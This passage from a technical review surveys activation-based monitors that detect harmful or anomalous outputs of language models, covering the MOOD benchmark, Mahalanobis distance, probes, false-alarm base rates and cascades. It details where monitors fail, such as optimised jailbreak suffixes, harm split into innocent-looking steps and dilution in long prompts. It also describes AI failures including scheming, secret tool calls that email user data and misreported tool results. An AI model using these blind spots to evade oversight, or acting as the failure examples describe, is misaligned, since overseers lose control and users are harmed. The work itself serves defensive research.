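The number of dimensions a detector has to monitor also differs from the number along which safe replies vary. In the example, code that moves along the recipe axis is unusual because safe code never does, and a detector that kept only the code axis would miss it. This may be one reason separate masks did worse than a shared one. Another possible reason is that the detector applies one threshold to all distances, even though distances measured with different masks aren't directly comparable.

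Harmful and safe replies mostly activated the same features in the mask. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the masked features active in most safe replies and those active in most harmful ones. The median overlap between the two lists was at least 94% in every model, so the replies differ mainly in how strongly they activate these features. The analysis covers only features in the mask, which favours features common in safe data, so it can't show whether harmful replies also activate rare features outside it.

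### How many safe examples the method needs

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the shared-mask detector can differ from the ideal version that they would get with unlimited safe data. With high probability, the two make different decisions on at most a share

$$\eta + L\left[\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)\right]$$

of safe inputs. Here $n$ is the number of safe examples, $K$ the number of clusters, $\pi$ the share of safe inputs in the smallest cluster, and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The local dimension $s$ is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. The constants $v$ and $B$ measure how widely activations spread around their cluster's centre, $L$ measures how many safe inputs lie near the threshold, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ cover errors in the clustering.

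If everything else stays the same, doubling $s$ doubles the number of safe examples needed to keep the square-root term at the same size. The total number of features, $d$, doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only for finding the right mask, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the least common feature in the mask and the most common one outside it. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 16,384 features to ten times as many raises this requirement by only 16%.

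The gap $\gamma$ is a more serious obstacle. With about 165,000 safe examples, the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.026. But frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between each of the 400 most common features and the next most common one is at most 0.0025. A gap of that size would require about 18 million examples. Confusing two features with nearly equal frequencies probably does little harm, so this is more a limitation of the proof than of the method.

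The clustering uses all 16,384 features, but the bound doesn't cover how clustering errors grow with the number of features. It also doesn't cover harmful inputs. It shows that the detector can learn what safe data look like from a reasonable number of examples, but the detector will still miss a harmful input that looks the same as safe data in the masked features. Chen and colleagues also make this distinction.

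### New benign topics and 1% of the labels

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar benign datasets to the test, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. The shared-mask detector's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new benign ones.

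In the same test, recall for Ministral at that threshold is 68% when the three harm categories count equally but only 5% when all harmful examples count equally, so the detector probably misses nearly everything in the largest category. For Qwen3, the corresponding figures are 43% and less than 0.1%.

The researchers then rescaled the scores with a small number of labels. They replaced each score $s$ in cluster $c$ with $a_c s + b_c$, choosing $a_c$ and $b_c$ with 1% of the harmful examples, 1% of the new benign ones and half of the held-out safe data. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. The method with learned masks reached 0.976 to 0.990, slightly above the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981. False alarms on the new benign data fell to at most 4.1%.

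Even one per cent of this dataset contains about 3,100 harmful examples. With about ten examples each of harmful and new benign replies, AUROC rose to between 0.730 and 0.892, a large improvement for so few labels.

The rescaling works because the two groups fall into different clusters. Half of the harmful examples are in two to nine clusters, depending on the model, and half of the new benign ones are in one to three others, so raising or lowering the scores of whole clusters separates most of them. But the rescaling relies on labels, and the test contains the same kinds of harm as the labelled examples. The rescaling would make a new kind of harm harder to detect if it fell into one of the benign clusters.

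Deliberate attacks easily defeat the original detector. Chen and colleagues used harmful requests with an added suffix that was optimised to prevent refusals but not to avoid detection. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 AdvBench requests in Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 in Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them.

### Models with a hidden quirk

Harm may also come from a change in how a model reaches its answers, even when the request is ordinary. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, researchers look for such changes in the model's internal state. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether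 the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

Averaged over the tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 in Mistral and 0.741 in Llama, and the local outlier factor had 0.846 and 0.762. Counting the sparse autoencoder features that had never been active in the trusted data gave 0.737 in Llama. The scores tended to do well on the same tasks and layers, where the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and 0.99 with the feature count's. If the quirk barely changes the activations, switching to another score or set of coordinates doesn't help much.

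The task mattered far more. In Llama, the average over detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks but only 0.42 to 0.53 on five other tasks. Llama hadn't properly learned the quirk in three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned the quirk in the other two, judging sentiment and comparing city populations, but the averages were still only 0.53 and 0.49.

Johnston and colleagues also measured Mahalanobis distance using only the top principal components. Their summary of results lists only the distance using all components, so the experiment doesn't show whether the low-variance components were necessary.

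They did report results for another way of choosing a direction, which requires unlabelled examples from the test data. It rescales the test activations by the spread of the trusted ones and finds the direction in which they then vary most. Combining distance along this direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance raised the average AUROC to 0.936 in Mistral and 0.791 in Llama. This works if anomalies are common enough to add noticeable variance. By the $p(1-p)m^2$ formula, a harm that occurs once in a thousand cases would add very little.

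### A fingerprint across the layers

A Mahalanobis detector also needs enough benign data to estimate the covariance matrix. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,897 components have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the formula divides by it. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid this by ignoring correlations between coordinates. At the last token of the prompt, they take the change from each layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and compute

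$$s_\ell = \left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert,$$

dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation in 200 clean examples. As in HERALD, this leaves one number per layer. A second Mahalanobis distance, which does take correlations between layers into account, combines these numbers into one.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives more weight to coordinates that normally vary little, where Min and colleagues say the signal is strongest. But a principal component combines coordinates, and it can vary little even when none of them does. In Tveten's example with a correlation of 0.8, both variables have a standard deviation of 1, so this method gives (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) the same distance, 2.1. The full Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 1.6 for the first point and 4.7 for the second.

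The method works well on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. After Min and colleagues excluded two faulty test models, the detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Using one late layer instead of all layers raised the miss rate from 0.9% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, because the signal often appeared in earlier layers.

Plain harmful requests, without a trigger or a disguise, are much harder to detect:

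| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Recall expected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 16.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 22% | 44% |

The last column assumes that clean and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width. The same detector flagged at least 92% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, so in Llama it apparently responds much more to strange framing than to harmful content. Even the high figure for Qwen2.5-14B may partly reflect unfamiliar wording, because the comparison lacks benign requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. Min and colleagues report that general instructions don't work as calibration data for email or coding questions, which shows that the score also reacts to harmless changes in setting.

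### Detectors that work inside a small subspace

Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't always require the small components. The nine largest components of the image classifier detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.881. Llorente-Saguer's angle-based detector also did well with ten components, though the data may have contained a punctuation cue.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) projects activations from eight layers into a low-dimensional subspace and measures their squared Mahalanobis distances to the average benign instruction and the average malicious instruction. Its score is the distance to the benign average minus the distance to the malicious one. If both groups are normally distributed, this score is twice the log-ratio of their densities, up to a constant, so no other score in the subspace separates them better.

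TrajGuard applies this score while the model is writing its reply. Jailbreak prompts often start close to benign ones in the subspace, but the activations drift towards the malicious group as the model starts writing the harmful content. When the score stays high for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model to judge the text. Across four models and twelve kinds of attack, this reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%.

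The subspace detector needs the language-model judge to achieve this. Without the judge, it adds 18.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate on benign prompts, compared with 1.0 point for the complete system. The detector also isn't a pure anomaly detector, because Liu and colleagues fitted it with 10,000 malicious instructions as well as 8,000 benign ones. Those examples define a harmful region, so the detector can miss unfamiliar activations that lie in other directions. It would not detect a new kind of harm if the replies didn't drift towards that region.

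## Monitors tested on failures withheld from their training

Testing a monitor on a novel harm requires knowing what its training data contained. Companies train their guard models on large safety datasets, so outsiders can rarely be sure that a failure is new to a particular model. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on tasks for computer-using agents, each of which split a harmful goal into steps that look harmless individually. Given only the first step, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps, the best one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27%. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged 15% to 17%, which suggests that training data limited them more than size did. But these results can't show whether the guards missed tasks because the tasks were new to them or because the tasks were hard.

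Feng and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training their own monitors. In May 2026 they released MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark with a deliberately restricted training set and seven test sets of failures left out of it. It is the most direct test so far of how monitors handle novel harms.

### Seven kinds of failure

The training conversations use prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human requests and preferences. One familiar unsafe conversation asks which countries have less intelligent people, and the reply names some. The withheld failures are:

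- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it with a letter-substitution cipher.
- Missing tools: the assistant misuses a software tool or misreports the result. In one example, a playlist tool returns an error and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls: the assistant uses a tool for something unrelated and doesn't mention it. Asked whether 17 is prime, it first emails the user's data to someone.
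- Insecure code: the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant's visible reasoning describes a hidden harmful goal, which its reply then pursues.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user excessively.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly encourages the user to act against their own interests.

To check whether the withheld failures had leaked into the guard's training set, Feng and colleagues wrote rules describing each failure and had a language model apply them to samples of conversations. In each test set, at least 92.8% of the conversations matched the description of that set's failure. In the training set, 7.8% matched the description of the "controlling" failure, and at most 2.9% matched any of the others. The researchers attribute most of the training-set matches to errors by the language model. They also found that the test and training conversations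 overlap substantially in length and reading level, so neither is enough to identify the failures.

The failures were withheld only from the monitor's safety training. The original training data for the underlying language models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, probably included text about jailbreaks and insecure code, as it would for the model behind a deployed monitor.

Other tests use a milder kind of novelty. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four of 16 risk topics from a guard's training data and reports that the guard still generalised to them. A harmful request on a new topic can resemble familiar harmful requests, whereas a hidden tool call follows an innocent request. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from the list of harms given to a model and tested whether the model could tell when unsafe content fell outside the list. Most models struggled,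 but a model can flag content as unsafe without recognising that its category is missing from the list.

### From 91% to 31%

The basic monitor in MOOD is a guard model that gives each conversation one score. Feng and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations and kept that threshold for every test set. They then added two anomaly scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-layer, last-token activation from those of safe training conversations. The other is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations predicts the text. The combined score is

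$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x).$$

The researchers chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the withheld failures had no influence on it. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Conversations | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
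| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

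The published average overstates recall on novel failures because one of its eight sets is the familiar unsafe conversations. Across the other seven sets, the guard catches 31.3% of failures on average. The anomaly scores add 7 to 8 percentage points, slightly more than in the published averages.

Performance varies widely between failures. The guard does best on controlling, but this may be the least novel of the seven because it had the most matches in the training set. The guard misses nearly all the deceptive tool calls and insecure code, and the anomaly scores barely help. These failures can also be hard to spot in the text. In one example of insecure code, the only flaw is a line that inserts a user-supplied value directly into a database command.

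Perplexity helps detect sycophancy because flattery makes many of the words surprising. It does little to detect failures in tool calls because it averages over the whole conversation. If ten tokens out of 500 are five times as surprising as the rest, the average surprise rises by only 8%.

Two other approaches did worse. An ensemble that used the highest output from five guards averaged 29.5% on the withheld failures because its members nearly always agreed. Feng and colleagues also asked a general instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation complied with written safety rules. It averaged 13.6%, partly because it gave some safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced a strict threshold. Yet it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other monitor based on Gemma 2 9B.

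The benefit of Mahalanobis distance also depends on the acceptable false-positive rate. It raises the published average only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a rate of 0.5%, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%.

### One line through the activations

To understand when Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the leading principal components of the activations in a guard based on Qwen2.5-32B. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the same line, while deceptive tool calls and insecure code lay far from it. The failures far from the line gained most from the distance score in relative terms, but not in percentage points:

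| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 32.0% | 54.2% | 22.2 | 69% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 | 500% |
| Hidden tool calls | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | from zero |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 | from zero |
| Scheming | 24.8% | 43.4% | 18.6 | 75% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 | 12% |
| Controlling | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 | 7% |

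So the plot predicts relative gains, but the monitor still misses over 96% of the failures that lie farthest from the line.

The weighted sum may be part of the reason, since a strongly negative guard score can cancel a high anomaly score. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, the monitor measures distances from the benign average, and it flags totals above 2. A hidden tool call with a guard score of −8 and a distance of 30 totals −2, so it passes. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a distance of only 20 totals 3, so the monitor flags it. A monitor that flagged inputs when either score was high would avoid this problem, though each score would need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 1%.

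EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports a similar link between geometry and detection in quirky models like those of Johnston and colleagues. The distance between the average activations in the normal and faulty contexts explained much of how well anomaly detectors worked. *Testing the Test* found that when a withheld class overlaps the normal data in image datasets, detection can fall to chance, or the withheld class can even score as more normal than the normal data.

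### Did training erase the differences?

Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training collapses distinctions that the labels don't require. This fits the theory, because a yes/no label needs only one number and the guard's training objective depends only on that label. Two kinds of safe conversation can then end up with similar activations, and so can a familiar failure and a novel one. *Position* argues more generally that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane.

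A plot of the leading components can't show how much variance lies in the other dimensions. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. A two-dimensional plot would show a band ten times as long as it is wide, yet the first coordinate would account for only 2.4% of the total variance.

Feng and colleagues also measured Mahalanobis distance in the original Gemma 2 9B, before safety training. Adding this distance to the guard raised average recall on the withheld failures only from 31.3% to 32.1%, while adding the distance measured in the trained guard's activations raised it to 38.1%. Safety training therefore made the activations more useful for detecting these failures, even if it erased some distinctions.

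The training may have reduced ordinary variation more than it reduced the shifts caused by unfamiliar failures. Reducing both equally would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The distance may also partly repeat the guard's own judgement. Feng and colleagues measure it only from safe conversations, so a conversation near the unsafe end of the line gets both a high distance and a high guard score. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an earlier guard, instead uses the distance to the nearer of the safe and unsafe averages. That score is high only for activations unlike either class, so it would miss a new failure that resembles familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard would have to catch it.

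### What the benchmark says about compression

None of MOOD's experiments varies the number of dimensions. They compare a guard's single score with a combination of that score and a distance computed from the full activation. The gain on jailbreaks shows that the activation contains useful information missing from the guard's score, but not how many dimensions that information occupies.

Mahalanobis distance may be a poor way to extract safety-relevant information from activations. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. An ordinary activation has a distance of about 64 in the whitened model with 4,096 dimensions, so most of each reported distance could come from ordinary variation. Measuring the distance within different numbers of principal components would show whether compression helps.

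Near-zero recall on insecure code and deceptive tool calls also doesn't prove that the activations lack the information needed to detect these failures. Yoo and Skapars tested this for deception by training a new probe on labelled examples, and doing the same for these failures would help show whether the information is there.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives a more direct test of compression to one number. It computes a single mean-difference direction from the pooled examples of ten sources and tests it on an eleventh. When the held-out source was OmniCompliance, which tests compliance with regulations, the direction had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.689 for Llama Guard 3. One number can therefore retain some useful information about examples from an unfamiliar source. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs correspond to recalls of only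 11% and 5% at a 1% false-positive rate.

### More varied training and larger models

A developer might hope that training on enough kinds of failure would prepare a guard for the next one. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained seven more guards, each on the original training set plus one of the test sets. For each failure, they measured the share of conversations flagged by at least one of the six guards that hadn't trained on it (the "union"). They compared this with a single guard trained on all six other failures together ("all-but-one"). If variety itself helps, the single guard should do better. For Gemma 2 9B, recall was:

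| Failure | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Across six base models and seven failures, the all-but-one guard beat the union in 19 of 42 comparisons, including all six for scheming. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably.

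The comparison probably understates the benefit of the single guard, because each guard in the union may flag a different 1% of safe conversations. The union's false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 6%, while the single guard's stays at 1%. On Gemma 2 9B, the single guard averages 51.8% on failures absent from its training, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both anomaly scores. Some of this gain comes from similarity between the test sets. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Insecure code, which does not closely resemble any of the other sets, remained almost undetected.

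Larger models helped too, but less consistently. In the Qwen2.5 family, the guard's average recall on withheld failures rose from 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% with 32 billion. Adding both anomaly scores to the smallest guard raised its recall to 29.9%, slightly above that of the 32-billion-parameter guard without them. In the Gemma 2 family, the recall of the guard with Mahalanobis distance rose from 25.1% to 38.1% between 2 and 9 billion parameters, then fell to 35.9% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which were the same for all sizes, were a poor fit for the largest model.

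### Harmless conversations in Swahili

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches a system's errors rather than by whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs. MOOD includes a test set of safe conversations translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar but contain no errors to catch. At the usual threshold, the guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

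Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The false-positive rate fell to 7.6%, while recall on the failures stayed the same.

The whitened model shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose Swahili shifts activations by 50 standard deviations along one direction, and the new examples make up 1% of the fitting data. By the $p(1-p)m^2$ formula, they raise the variance along that direction from 1 to about 26, which shrinks the shift to about 10 standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, the shift's contribution to the squared distance falls from about 28 times the normal spread of that distance to about 1 times, so most Swahili conversations no longer stand out.

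A harmful conversation in Swahili would lose the same part of its anomaly score, so the monitor would depend more on the guard. The guard's perfect record on safe Swahili conversations is little reassurance, because a guard that gave every Swahili conversation a low score would have the same record. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether its guards, like the detectors of Aziz and colleagues, tend to score them too low.

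## Monitors built for deployment and harms that are rare

Companies that monitor live traffic usually choose a harm in advance, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and generate thousands of examples of it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making bioweapons. The harm is then common in the training data even if it is very rare in traffic. This avoids the dilution that makes a mean-difference direction miss rare types, but only for types the developers thought to include. How many alarms are false still depends on how rare the harm is in traffic.

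### From many layers and tokens to one score

These monitors all output a single score, but they differ in how much they keep before computing it. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps the least. At each token, it concatenates the activations of every layer and projects them onto one direction, and a running average smooths the scores across tokens. In a model with 46 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, the projection reduces 188,416 numbers to one. It takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

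Anthropic tested the probe, which reads all the layers, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to get around a model's safeguards. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

A probe built by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reads only one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash but keeps more numbers per token. A small nonlinear network transforms each activation, and ten sets of learned weights then score the result. The probe takes weighted averages of these scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

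*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. At every token, the probe reduces the 5,120 numbers at one layer to 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so its score depends on the whole conversation so far. The probe has about 350,000 weights, all trained to detect cyber misuse, so its 64 features are a label-guided compression for one category of harm.

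The choice of activations matters as well as their number. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) compared linear probes on the residual stream with probes on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. It used log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For requests about chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored 7 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream in three models. But subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next gives the sum of that layer's attention and MLP outputs, so a probe that reads every layer already has access to much of this information. Separate outputs may just make the useful direction easier to learn.

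### What a million tokens do to a score

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of distribution shift, including prompts of up to a million tokens. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The false-positive rates therefore differ between probes:

| Test | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest running average | Selected nonlinear probe |
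|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
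| Benign multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts because of the dilution described earlier. The projection onto one direction doesn't explain the misses, since the other linear probe also gives each token a single number and missed only 1.7%.

Suppose benign tokens have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that 50 harmful tokens score 5 higher. The harmful tokens raise the average score by 7.9 of its standard deviations in a 1,000-token prompt, but by only 0.26 in a 900,000-token prompt.

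Using the highest score avoids this dilution but gives every benign token a chance to cause a false alarm. If one benign token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, the monitor would flag 1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens and almost all benign prompts with 900,000 tokens. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

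The selected probe averages over short windows and then takes the maximum, as a compromise between the two methods. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, reducing the share of long-prompt attacks that a standard attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Technical words in harmless conversations

Probes that react to a few high-scoring tokens also tend to flag harmless conversations between specialists. He and colleagues found that biology and chemistry terms triggered such probes even after training on many benign scientific conversations. To reduce the influence of any single word, they score overlapping windows of 16 tokens and average the eight highest scores during training. They also penalise uneven scores on benign examples.

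On the biology tests, the method raised recall at 1% false positives by 36% relative to the baseline, and AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC improvement would raise recall by only about 11%. The larger gain suggests that the method mainly lowered the scores of the highest-scoring benign conversations.

The method needs less widespread evidence than it may seem to, because neighbouring windows overlap by 15 tokens and a single 23-token passage fills eight of them. He et al. report that long professional conversations with many technical terms still cause false alarms.

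A monitor with a low average false-positive rate can still have a much higher rate on one topic. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of all conversations, and all of those are among the 1% about professional biology, it wrongly refuses 5% of the biology conversations.

### What extra capacity buys

Alfano and colleagues compared their recurrent probe with a small nonlinear network that scores each token separately, and with Kimi K3, a large language model that reads the text. They divided sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and set thresholds to flag at most 1% of benign sessions in a validation set. Recall was:

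| Detector | Harmful passages | Sessions containing harm | Isolated harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network without memory | 50% | 76% | 67% |
| Recurrent probe | 65% | 80% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 28% | 65% | 58% |

Memory helped most with finding where in a session the harm occurred, less with recognising that a session contained harm, and hardly at all with isolated requests. Kimi K3 flagged 0.1% of benign isolated requests, while the probes flagged about 2%. It also performed slightly better than the probes on isolated requests over the range of false-positive rates up to 10%.

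With 10,000 labelled passages, the recurrent probe performed about as well as the simpler network, and its extra capacity helped only with more data. Nobody has 10,000 real examples of a very rare harm, although developers can generate synthetic ones if they can describe the harm. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe, so it doesn't measure how much the nonlinear features add.

Larger classifiers don't always outperform linear probes. He et al. compared their linear probe with a fine-tuned language model that had about 90 million trainable parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two had nearly equal log-space AUROCs on biology (82.2% for the probe and 82.4% for the classifier), and the probe scored higher on chemistry (76.3% against 66.4%).

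The classifier did better than the probe, by 74.0% to 66.5%, on data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which trains probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, a broader target than one category of weapon. He and colleagues suggest that the probe did worse because the category is loosely defined and the conversations are short, at about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. This is some evidence that one linear score works best for a narrow, well-defined harm.

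*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds capacity only when needed. Its polynomial probe starts with the ordinary linear score and can add products of coordinates:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \cdots$$

The monitor can stop after the linear terms on easy inputs. It can compute higher-order terms when an input is difficult or when the developer has more computation available.

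Products help when the meaning of one coordinate depends on another. For example, the first coordinate might be 1 for installing software and −1 for disabling it, and the second might be 1 for malware and −1 for a firewall. Installing malware (1, 1) and disabling a firewall (−1, −1) are harmful, and the other two combinations are benign. Both classes average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with log loss can do no better than a constant guess, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for every harmful case and −1 for every benign one. With 4,096 coordinates, however, there are about 8.4 million distinct squares and products. The language model may also have already computed the useful combination, and a linear probe could then read it directly.

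Developers can instead ask the language model about the monitored behaviour and apply a probe to its activations after the question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), by OpenAI's interpretability team, compares this method with ordinary probes. Adding the question improved detection most when there was little training data or the test data differed from it, but it requires extra computation for each monitored task. Where that is too much computation, the paper recommends probes on sparse autoencoder features, which outperformed probes on raw activations in its tests. Moustafa and colleagues found that autoencoder features did not improve their probes for lies, so the advantage seems to depend on the task.

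### A hundred harmful messages in a million

As noted earlier, a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms if 100 of a million messages are harmful. A monitor with 80% recall catches 80 of the 100. In general, if a share $p$ of messages is harmful, and the monitor has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Here it is about 0.8%, or one alarm in 126.

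These rates are realistic. At its stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 80.2% of sessions containing harm and flagged 0.98% of benign ones. On deployment data alone, it detected 72.7% and flagged 1.32%. In a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, that would mean 73 catches and about 13,200 false alarms. On a separate collection of 3,217 benign coding sessions, it flagged only 0.09%, or about 900 false alarms in a million. The number of false alarms can therefore vary about fifteenfold depending on what benign users are doing.

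Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful messages. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with 80% recall at 1% false positives would catch only 16% of harmful messages once its threshold was high enough for half of its alarms to be correct.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) gives an example in which the harm is less rare. A probe on Qwen3-32B caught 31 of 38 calls in which an agent leaked information, and it flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks. If one call in 10,000 were a leak, only about one alarm in 670 would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

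False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If they had occurred independently at the intended rate of 5% per call, 69% of episodes would have had at least one false alarm. In fact 59% did, because alarms tended to occur in the same episodes. A developer who wants to stop whole episodes therefore needs a stricter threshold. With a threshold set per episode, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes.

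### Cheap scores first, fuller readings later

A *cascade* reduces this problem by using a score that takes little compute to decide which inputs to examine more closely. Suppose a probe passes 95% of harmful messages and 5% of benign ones to a larger classifier, which then flags 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the benign ones. With 100 harmful messages in a million, the classifier reads about 50,000 messages, or 5% of the traffic. It catches about 86 harmful messages and raises about 500 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms are correct, up from 0.8%. In practice, the classifier may make more mistakes, because the benign messages that fool the probe are often difficult to classify.

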